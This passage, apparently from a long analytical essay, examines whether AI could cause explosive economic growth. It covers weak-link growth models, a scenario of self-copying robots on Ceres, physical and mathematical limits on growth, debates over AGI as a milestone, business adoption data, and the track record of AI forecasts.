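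Crossing the threshold also may not have a noticeable effect soon. In a simplified version of the model, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. With the computer industry's figures, this gives 22 or 23 years, though the full simulation takes about 40 because weak links slow growth. With g at 2% and Φ at 1.02, the same formula gives 2,500 years, so an economy can be "explosive" in the mathematical sense and show no sign of it for centuries.

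### Whether anyone would see an explosion coming

Nordhaus proposed tests that could show whether a singularity was approaching. He simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, in which machines improve by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 1.25. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes how growth in this economy accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because machines slowly take over a larger share of production.

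Nordhaus used the simulation to identify six signs of an approaching singularity to look for in economic data. For example, productivity growth should speed up, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital should approach 100%. Four of the six trends were going the wrong way, including productivity growth, which was slowing, so Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, states this conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

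The tests are useful because they turn a vague claim into measurements that economists can repeat. They gave good evidence against the claim Nordhaus was examining, that decades of cheaper computing were already leading to a singularity. They are weaker evidence about AGI because the data come from a period when computers could do only a limited range of tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the historical pattern, the economy that eventually explodes and the one that eventually slows to 0.5% growth are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. They differ only in whether machines can ever do the last few tasks, and economic statistics can't show this until machines get close to those tasks. The absence of acceleration today is therefore good evidence against an explosion that has already begun, but not against a later one. The acceleration in their faster simulation would be easier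 to detect, because growth rises from 4.2% to 6.1% a year within the first decade.

### Weak links as targets for research

In March 2026, Coey objected in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there was nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. Coey was responding to the January version, in which Jones and Tonetti simulated only the historical pattern and found output 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than without faster growth. They have since added the Moore's-law simulation, which addresses part of the criticism but does not change the model's structure.

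Coey's best point is that research in the model cannot be aimed at weak links. A single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In reality, companies gain most from automating whatever is holding them back, and Jones agrees that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. If AI made coding almost free, investors would move money to robots, drug trials or whatever had become the slowest step, and weak links would disappear sooner than in the model.

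But a strong incentive does not guarantee quick results. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. Companies were still working on them more than twenty years after a famous robot-car race in 2005, even though there was an obvious market throughout. Jones and Tonetti also list tasks that they expect people to do for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Customers may want a person for some of this work even when a machine can do it.

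Coey also points out that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. In the model, better AI affects research only by raising the output of the whole economy, part of which funds more research. The loop inside AI laboratories, where AI helps build better AI, is much more direct and could run faster. Leaving it out biases the model towards slow growth by an unknown amount, because estimates of the loop's strength are so uncertain.

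A third objection concerns the equation for research:

growth in ideas = constant × R^λ × Q^φ

R is spending on research and Q is the stock of ideas. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on past research. Coey suggests that AI could raise both, because it helps scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase Jones and Tonetti's Φ for private business from 0.95 to 1.43, enough for growth to explode. Starting from 2% growth, the simplified formula would then give an explosion after about 116 years, so this change alone would not bring one within the next few decades.

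Coey would also add "digital workers" to the model, with their own supply that grows through investment. The model already lets machines replace workers completely within a task, so this addition matters less than it may seem. A digital worker is a machine that becomes good at many tasks at once, so adding digital workers would change how quickly machines spread from task to task, a rate that Jones and Tonetti took from the historical record. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

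The most optimistic forecasts depend on this spread. One predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, enough to double the economy every two years and eight months. It assumes that robots will match people at general physical work by around 2030. Growth would then be limited by other constraints, such as energy, rather than by human labour, and σ between human and machine tasks would hardly matter. The conclusion follows if the robots arrive on time, but progress on computer tasks is only indirect evidence that they will. Software can spread in a day, whereas manufacturers have to build each robot and make it reliable in homes and on building sites.

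### Feedback between several kinds of research

In April 2026, Davidson and colleagues modeled much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas, while Davidson and colleagues use a network of research fields in which progress in one helps the others. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth explodes if these two effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could do so alone.

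Feedback loops that are too weak to cause explosive growth separately can cause it together. Suppose that each doubling of total research effort so far brings 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.3 of a doubling in chip performance. If AI does all the research, the amount of research depends on software and chips multiplied together, so it rises by 0.9 of a doubling, which is not quite enough to sustain acceleration. Now suppose that the richer economy also buys more chips, which adds another 0.2. Each doubling of effort then produces 1.1 further doublings, and growth accelerates until something else limits it. Someone who studied only software, with returns of 0.6, would have concluded that an explosion was not a danger.

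This is why their simulation reaches a singularity within six years even though it automates only 5% of the work outside software research. But the six years start once AI has fully automated software research, and the model does not predict when that will happen. The result also depends on how the fields interact. In their survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating the production of goods can raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research alone may not.

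Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would accept this, since growth in their model explodes once machines take over the last weak links. They disagree mostly about speed. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the set of tasks that only people do takes 41 years to halve. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it takes 17 years. An economic explosion within a decade would require automation to spread several times faster than that.

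AI companies report much faster automation of their own research, as in Anthropic's figures for 2026, but this research is unusually well suited to automation. It happens on computers, the results are often easy to check, and the people who build the tools also use them. A better test would be whether automation has accelerated in construction, health care and transport.

Expert opinion is less neatly divided than Coey's title suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group, including the AI employees, expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, which is above the official forecasts of about 2% but far from explosive. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) instead inferred expectations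 from how much companies are investing. It found that AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, with long-run growth averaging about 7% a year. The investment data seems to imply a bigger change than most survey answers do, but the range is too wide to rule out much.

### What GDP misses

Economists measure growth in GDP by weighting each good by its share of spending. A good that becomes nearly free has hardly any weight, however much people use it. Farming once employed most people, but its share of GDP in rich countries has fallen towards zero because food became abundant and cheap. Similarly, AI could give everyone excellent legal and medical advice while the recorded output of lawyers and doctors fell.

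People's lives can also change greatly while the growth rate stays steady. American income per person grew about 2% a year for 150 years, which made it nearly twenty times higher. Electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during that time without lastingly changing the growth rate. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next of them. AI could therefore have transformed people's lives by 2075 even if growth that year were 2.5%.

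GDP can exaggerate change too. It counts investment as well as consumption, so an economy that used most of its output to build data centres and robots could grow very fast while households had little more to consume. Some things people want, such as a house on a particular beach or a seat at a particular concert, also remain scarce however productive machines become. Even if incomes rose without limit, as they do in some models, the prices of these things would rise too, and the number of people who could have them would stay the same.

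A sector's share of GDP also doesn't show how much damage its failure could cause. With σ at 1/2, infinite software would raise output by 2%, but losing 99% of software would cut output by two-thirds if nothing else could replace it. Jones warns that, because of weak links, the dangers of AI may arrive sooner than its benefits. Large economic gains require machines to take over nearly every link in the chain, but an attacker who used AI to break into the financial system would need to damage only one.

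## A robot industry that copies itself until it meets physical limits

Weak links slow an economy whose machines still depend on people. In the Second Thoughts essay, Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI imagined a robot industry that runs without human help. In his scenario, a company or government starts a trillion-dollar project in 2055 and lands ten thousand advanced robots on Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, with the equipment to mine it and build factories. The robots double their number and their equipment every year, so after ten doublings, in 2065, there are about ten million. By then, better materials, fusion power and economies of scale have cut the doubling time to six months. Twenty more doublings bring the total to ten trillion in 2075.

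The robots also build data centres. By 2075, these run ten trillion digital minds that do only research, with a trillion of the robots as their laboratory technicians. Newman estimates that this is about a million times as much research as humans do, which is right if the world has roughly ten million human researchers. The growth is exponential throughout, apart from one jump in its rate.

### Why Newman chose an asteroid

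Newman is usually sceptical of forecasts of rapid change. He accepts that regulation, fear of job losses, politics and bottlenecks will slow AI down for a while, and he wrote the scenario to show that advanced AI could eventually get around these obstacles. Ceres has no workers to displace and no residents to object, and he assumes that work there would not have to wait for permits or environmental reviews.

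The legal part of the argument is too simple, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. But the project would need only one willing government, so this requirement hardly weakens the overall argument.

The assumption that the robots are self-sufficient matters far more. Suppose they could make everything except one kilogram of computer chips per robot. The last doubling before 2075 would then require five billion tonnes of chips from Earth in six months, more than twice the weight of all the steel the world makes in a year. If the robots had to import even one part, their industry could grow only as fast as the factories on Earth that made it.

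Newman expects the robots' vast intellectual resources to overcome such bottlenecks as they arise. This is plausible for 2075, when the scenario has ten trillion digital minds, but less so for 2055, when ten thousand robots have to turn rock and ice into refineries and chip factories. A reader of the essay pointed out that the scenario may not need AGI, since machines that could copy themselves and correct their own errors might spread without human-level abilities. The hardest requirement may therefore be the ability to manufacture everything the robots need, rather than intelligence.

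### When Ceres runs out

Newman's scenario stops in 2075, but the arithmetic can continue. Suppose that each robot, with its share of the factories and data centres, weighs one tonne, that every kilogram of Ceres is usable, and that the doubling time stays at six months. Ceres has a mass of about 9.4 × 10^20 kg, and the ten trillion robots of 2075 weigh about 1.07 × 10^16 kg. The number of doublings left is:

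log₂(9.4 × 10^20 / 1.07 × 10^16) ≈ 16.4

At two doublings a year, the robots use up Ceres in just over eight years, finishing in 2083. Three and a half years before then, they have used less than 1% of it.

One tonne is a guess, and probably too low for the scenario as Newman describes it, in which Ceres is "noticeably depleted" by 2075. If that means 1% of its mass, each robot and its equipment weigh nearly 900 tonnes, and the rest of Ceres lasts only a little over three years. But making each robot a thousand times heavier or lighter moves the date Ceres runs out by only five years. Larger supplies of matter would not last much longer.

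| Supply of matter | Mass (kg) | Doublings after 2075 | Year it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 9.4 × 10^20 | 16 | 2083 |
| A planet like Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 29 | 2089 |
| The Sun | 2.0 × 10^30 | 47 | 2098 |
| The Milky Way (high estimate) | 9 × 10^42 | 89 | 2119 |

Heat would probably stop the doubling on Ceres before the robots ran out of material. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes roughly 20 billion joules, or a little over a kilowatt for six months. If each robot and its equipment used one kilowatt, ten trillion of them would give off 10^16 watts of heat from a surface about the size of Argentina. The surface would have to be at about 240 °C to radiate this into space. After four more doublings, which would take two years, it would reach about 750 °C, hot enough to melt aluminium. The robots could build radiators in space or move to other asteroids, so heat limits only how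 many can work in one place.

### Energy and heat on Earth

Ordinary growth rates also lead to physical limits, though more slowly. *The future of growth* (Vinding 2017) reports the physicist Tom Murphy's example of energy use that grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, energy use would exceed the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500. The table repeats the calculation for three growth rates, starting from the present 18 terawatts and treating the galaxy as 100 billion Suns.

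| Growth in energy use | Years to match all sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun | Years to match the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 460 | 1,550 | 2,830 |
| 2.3% a year | 400 | 1,350 | 2,460 |
| 3% a year | 310 | 1,040 | 1,900 |

Fusion power would not change these dates, because after 1,350 years of 2.3% annual growth any power source would have to produce more power than the Sun. Vinding calculates that turning all the galaxy's loose ordinary matter into new stars would allow only about 50 more years of growth.

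Earth would become too hot long before that. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, even if producing it releases no carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse effect of human emissions. They estimate the warming from a simple balance between the energy that reaches the planet and the energy that it radiates. With their values for Earth, the warming in degrees is:

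ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in the same units as Q. A rise of 6 degrees, which might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, requires about 500 times the present waste heat. A rise of 42 degrees, at which the planet could start to lose its water, requires about 4,300 times the present amount. If waste heat grows by 2% a year, it would reach these levels in about 310 and 420 years. At 2.3%, according to UC San Diego's account of Murphy's work, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

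Solar power helps a little, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. But panels also absorb light that the ground would have reflected. In the best case that Balbi and Lingam consider, this extra heat equals about 30% of the power the panels collect. At 2% growth, that would delay the warming by about 60 years. An industry that keeps expanding therefore has to leave the planet, as Newman's does, or stop growing within a few centuries.

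### The speed of light

An industry in space can use only the matter and energy that its ships have reached. Even if they travel in all directions at the speed of light, after t years they have reached only a sphere with a radius of t light years. If matter is evenly spread, the supply within that sphere grows in proportion to t³. Its annual growth rate is then 3/t, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Demand that grows at any fixed percentage rate would therefore eventually exceed the supply.

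The real supply would grow even more slowly. The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so once ships had passed its upper and lower edges, the supply would grow only with the square of time. The accelerating expansion of the universe puts most other galaxies permanently out of reach, so the total supply is finite.

Newman's robots would reach this limit within three decades. Ships that left at the speed of light in 2075 would have reached a few hundred stars by 2103, most of them smaller than the Sun. By then, robots that kept doubling every six months would need the mass of nearly 400 Suns. The robots could not use up the galaxy in 2119, because most of it would still be tens of thousands of light years away.

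In *This Can't Go On*, the writer Holden Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He calculates that 2% growth for 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Faster growth would reach similar limits sooner, in at most 250 years if the economy doubled every year and in 20 years if it doubled every month. Karnofsky suggests reading models that predict infinite growth this century as predictions that growth will be as fast as possible until it meets a limit.

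Computing also has physical limits. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that computers could keep improving at the pace of Moore's law for about 250 years before a one-kilogram machine reached its theoretical maximum. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could keep up that pace for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light.

Vinding concludes that growth rates must fall to nearly zero within a time that is short on a cosmic scale. He also suggests that the fastest growth may already be over, since the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the 1960s and only about 3% recently. The first claim is well supported, but the second does not follow from physics, because limits centuries away cannot show whether growth will speed up or slow down in the next few decades. Vinding considers whether our physics could be wrong, in which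 case people might travel faster than light or create new universes. He thinks this unlikely, and points out that the true limits could also be lower than the estimates.

### A mathematical limit on improvement

Some limits are mathematical, and extra matter or energy cannot remove them. AI models use much of their computing time to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true limit.

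AI settled the question in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI first brought the exponent down to 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that achieves it. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. The proof is by contradiction. A better algorithm could be used repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether a list contains duplicates, until they were smaller than another theorem allows, so no better algorithm can exist. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked version of the proof, and two independent proof checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

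The result also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices of any size takes at least about half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions. For two matrices with a million rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 10^18 multiplications, and any exact method takes at least about 16 trillion. No exact algorithm, however intelligent its designer, can therefore reduce the count by more than a factor of about 63,000.

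In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he was shocked to finally learn the exact exponent, and even more shocked that AI could prove any limit above 2. He had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The same evening, OpenAI released a matching limit for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s needs about N log N steps for N data points, and the true minimum is close to N times the square root of log N. For a million points, that is only four or five times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

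These limits apply to particular calculations, not to intelligence. Better chips could do each multiplication faster, approximate answers might be good enough, and somebody could design AI that needs fewer large matrix products. Maier expects no change to practical computing. But the case shows that rapid progress can end abruptly. After Strassen, researchers took 55 years to lower the exponent from 2.81 to 2.371. AI then took it to its lowest possible value within months.

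### Whether value can grow without matter or energy

Economic growth is growth in value, which need not require more matter or energy. The economist Noah Smith made this point in *Murphy's Law* (2012), a response to Murphy's argument that limits on energy would eventually end economic growth. Smith agrees that energy use cannot grow exponentially forever, but says economists never assumed it would. Their "long-term" trends cover a few decades, not thousands of years.

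Smith's example is a virtual apple that gives an uploaded mind as much pleasure as a real one, for far less energy. Murphy had objected that some people would refuse to live in a virtual world, but Smith replies that the economy would still grow if a hundred people stayed outside and everyone else became richer. Murphy had also argued that energy could never become arbitrarily cheap, because somebody could then buy all of it and halt the economy. Smith points out that air is cheap, finite and essential, yet nobody tries to buy it all, because the price would rise until the buyer had to stop. Murphy conceded that knowledge and quality of life could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy, though he preferred to call this "development".

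Smith is right that the economy need not stop growing when energy use must, but this doesn't show that value can grow without limit. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky imagines that the best second of somebody's life was worth as much as the world's annual output, and calls a year of such seconds a "perfect year". If every atom in the galaxy were a person living a perfect year, the total would be worth about 3 × 10^77 times today's economy. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,010 years. If it continued for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be worth about 20 billion times as much as a perfect year.

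Karnofsky accepts that this is possible in theory, but sees no reason to expect a trend that is only about two centuries old to continue for another ten thousand years. He thinks that if people learned which arrangements of matter they value most, they would probably approach the best one quickly instead of improving by 2% every year.

Another version of Smith's reply is that value depends on how matter is arranged, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous. Even a Go board has more legal positions than there are atoms in the visible universe. Vinding answers that people pay for the song a file contains, not for all the songs it could have contained. This answer is weak, because having more possible songs to choose from can make the best one better. Vinding adds that every economy has to move goods or information, which takes energy.

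A limited amount of matter and energy in a limited space has a finite number of distinguishable states. Whatever people value, at least one of those states must be the best, so value at any one time has a maximum. But we can't tell from physics how high that maximum is. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram computer could hold 10^31 bits, which allows 2^(10^31) different states, so nobody would run out of new arrangements to try. Smith suggests that growth could end much sooner if people learned to change their own desires until they were satisfied with what they had, because they would then have no reason to want more.

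### How much room is left

Some physical limits are already close. In a separate essay, Vinding notes that most machines and power plants run at 15% to 40% of their maximum possible efficiency, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. Waste heat would cause severe warming if energy use on Earth rose beyond a few hundred times the present level. An economy within that limit could still be far larger than today's.

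Away from Earth, the limits are much higher. The Sun gives off about 21 trillion times as much energy as people now use, so an industry that captured only a millionth of it would have about 20 million times today's supply. If the robots turned all of Ceres into one-tonne machines, there would be more than 100 million for every person now alive. These limits rule out an infinite industry and endless exponential growth in matter or energy, but they leave room for a vast industry. The more immediate obstacle is that nobody has yet built an industry that can make all its own parts without people.

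## The claim that AGI is a point after which everything changes

A robot industry that needs no people would take years to build even if AGI already existed. But many people describe AGI as a single moment that divides history into before and after. This is a claim about how suddenly the change would come, which is separate from its size, since even a vast change can come so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

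The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone after which everything changes. They expect that nobody will be able to tell when AGI has arrived and that its arrival will have no immediate effect on the world. They think its long-term effects depend on what people do with it.

### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Many people in AI pursue AGI the way the Manhattan Project pursued the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why a bomb made sense as a goal. Everyone could see whether the project had succeeded, because a bomb either explodes or does not. Success also had an immediate effect. Within a month of the first test, in July 1945, the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan and Japan had announced its surrender.

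No single event would mark the arrival of AGI as clearly as the first nuclear explosion marked the arrival of nuclear weapons. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether systems meet that definition depends on the economy as well as on their abilities. For example, an AI system cannot replace a medical researcher unless people allow it to run experiments on patients. Other definitions require genuine understanding, which researchers have no reliable way to detect. The most common definitions rely on test scores, but developers can train a system to pass a test without making it useful at work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect.

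Events in 2026 support them on this point. Stripe's founders dated the singularity to 1 January, Altman announced it in July and Clark in October, each on different evidence, whereas there was no dispute about whether the atomic bomb had gone off.

Small changes in definition also move the expected date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded, but a milestone whose expected date depends so much on wording is a poor basis for planning.

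A change can still be large when its starting point is unclear. Historians cannot name the day the Industrial Revolution began, yet it transformed how most people live. The milestone argument weakens the claim that everything will change on a particular day, but hardly affects the claim that this will happen within a decade.

People can also make AGI a milestone by agreement. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. An accountant could establish whether that had happened, and it would matter a great deal to both companies. But a system could earn that much by being cheap and popular, so reaching the milestone would be weak evidence of its intelligence.

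A more meaningful threshold might resemble the critical mass in a nuclear bomb. Uranium explodes only above this mass, when each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average. Models of self-improving AI have a similar threshold, above which each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement will run away, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for it. They add that runaway self-improvement is not the same as AGI, since either could come without the other. AI might also cross this threshold without anyone noticing at first, whereas a critical mass of uranium explodes in about a millionth of a second.

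### Whether AGI could speed its own adoption

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often confuse. First, an AI system with a given ability exists inside the company that made it. Later, people build it into widely used products and ways of working. It measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security only after that. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

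Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap between the first stage and the last to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers. Electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Many owners at first just replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory. Companies that adopt AI likewise have to develop suitable products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to change laws. Meanwhile, workers move to tasks that AI cannot yet do. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was exceptional because that growth lasted for decades.

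The main reply is that AGI could do much of this work itself. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but AGI could by definition do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, including that of engineers, trainers and management consultants. Sarma and colleagues, who treat the speed of transformation as one of three central disputes about AGI, set out this case. Highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. Competition between companies and countries would push everyone to adopt them quickly. If so, the history of electricity would be a poor guide.

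This argument is strong for delays caused by a shortage of skilled work, but many delays have other causes. AGI could write a hospital's application to a regulator in a minute, but the regulator might still require two years of patient results. Factories also replace expensive equipment only when it wears out or becomes uncompetitive, and voters or trade unions may oppose the change. In software and finance, where a shortage of skilled work is the main obstacle, AGI would therefore probably spread much faster than electricity did. It would probably spread more slowly in medicine and construction.

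Harmful uses are an important exception because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a dangerous ability can have serious consequences before most people use the system that has it. A single group could use such a system to attack a power grid while most companies were still training their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ability is different from power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. They expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep AI under human oversight. That may well be true of most companies, but safety could depend on the least careful user. For this kind of risk, when an ability first exists matters more than they allow.

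### Adoption at the end of 2026

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The overall share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, traces the same survey back to September 2023, when 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods and services. That share had reached about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began to ask about AI in any part of a business, and the figure jumped to about 18%.

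AI use has so far changed little else. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed their number of employees over the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between adding and cutting staff. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That share is much higher than in the Census survey, probably because the two surveys covered different firms and asked different questions. But nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

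The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap between individual workers and whole companies. Only 37% of companies in its 2026 survey had seen any effect of AI on their operating profit (Estrada, *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done*, 2026). That share had not risen in a year, although about 80% of respondents who used AI said it had made them more productive (ZDNet Korea, *AI로 일 빨라졌다*, 2026). Workers may spend the time they save on tasks that bring in no extra money, or the savings may be too small to show in a company's accounts.

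Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these figures, but so would someone who thinks AGI will spread rapidly, because today's systems still need people to fit them into a business. Sarma and colleagues add that electricity also produced no measurable productivity gain for decades, and AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

The figures also don't show how long adoption will take. The share of American businesses using AI rose from about 18% to 25% in roughly a year. If it keeps rising by seven percentage points a year, every business will use AI in about eleven years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, every business will use AI in about four. Neither calculation measures how deeply a business uses AI, because a company that has drafted one letter with it counts the same as one that has automated a department.

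Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence of this kind can resolve the dispute gradually. It may take systems far more capable than today's to show whether such systems can overcome the usual obstacles. Meanwhile, if AI is becoming able to install itself, small companies should benefit most, because they have the fewest specialists to install it. But *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's account of its own survey, reports that the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. These figures do not refute the argument that AGI would speed its own adoption, because current agents are not AGI, but they suggest that the process has hardly begun.

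### AGI as an argument that ends other arguments

Some critics focus on how people use the claim that AGI would transform society, more than on whether it is true. In 2025, the AI Now Institute called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argued that a promise so vague and absolute takes priority over every other use of money or attention. It gave the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about data centres' energy use. Schmidt argued that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so the best hope is to build AGI and let it find a solution.

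AI Now objects that this hides the political work any solution would require. Schmidt's argument also undermines itself. AGI might design a cheaper power station, but governments and companies would still have to agree to build it and close the old ones. If people cannot co-operate well enough to use the clean energy they already have, a better design may not help much. The extra emissions also come before the benefits and are much more certain.

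*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why such promises can last so long. Ordinary product hype leads to disappointment when the product arrives and falls short. What the paper calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. This is nearly impossible to check in the present, so investors can stay excited for years. Supporters can also redefine a vague goal after a failure more easily than a precise one. Venture capitalists, who fund risky young companies in the hope of enormous returns, reward such promises.

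The charge fits some claims about AGI much better than others. Nobody can test the claim that AGI will one day change everything, because if it hasn't happened yet, it still could. But people in the same industry also make forecasts with numbers and dates, which anyone can check when the date comes. A missing date is therefore a better sign of deep hype than the size of the promise.

Müller and Spielkamp make a related complaint about inevitability in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems. They argue that governments often come to treat a speculative assumption about AGI as settled and plan around it. People then debate how to live with superintelligence, "given that it is coming", instead of which AI systems they want and who should build them.

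This is a fair objection to anyone who says that AGI will come whatever people do. Companies will invest more than a trillion dollars in AI-related work in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg, and each of them could invest less. Governments could also restrict the work. The objection does not apply to people who say only that AGI may come. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for, just as a city can build flood defences without believing that a flood is certain.

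All three criticisms describe motives and effects, which do not determine whether the claim is true. A drug company profits when doctors believe its drug works. That is a good reason to demand a trial, but the drug may still work. Similarly, an AI company's financial interest is a reason to check what its leaders say, but not evidence that they are wrong. Critics have interests too, since organisations that work on the present harms of AI compete with those that work on AGI for money and attention.

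### The record of long-range forecasts

The history of such predictions is a better reason for doubt. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams predicted that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He started from the rate at which coal production doubled and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. Fisher and Severini use this case in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) to show how old such reasoning is. They argue that disagreements about the long-term future of AI depend mostly on beliefs about history, which technical knowledge cannot settle.

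Fisher and Severini distinguish the strong claim that AI will certainly transform society from the weak claim that it probably will. Anyone making the strong claim would have to be sure that machines can be genuinely intelligent, that past patterns will continue over long periods, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Nobody can be sure of all three. Believing that AGI is inevitable can also help bring it about, because companies and governments that expect a rival to build it have a reason to build it first.

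Confident sceptics have done no better. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the spread of the internet. The curve implied that use would stop growing at about 72% of the population. Use in the United States has since reached about 92%. Fisher and Severini also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI trained on human examples would not perform better than humans. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematical problems.

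The case against long-range forecasts therefore counts against confidence on both sides. It also weakens as the forecast gets shorter. Someone who predicts the results of an AI test eighteen months ahead need only assume that the causes of recent progress will continue a little longer, not that history has followed one pattern since the invention of writing.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too low

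Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored forecasts of this shorter kind in October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He included forecasts from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. He also scored his own, having argued in March 2025 that AGI was a serious possibility by 2030.

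| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
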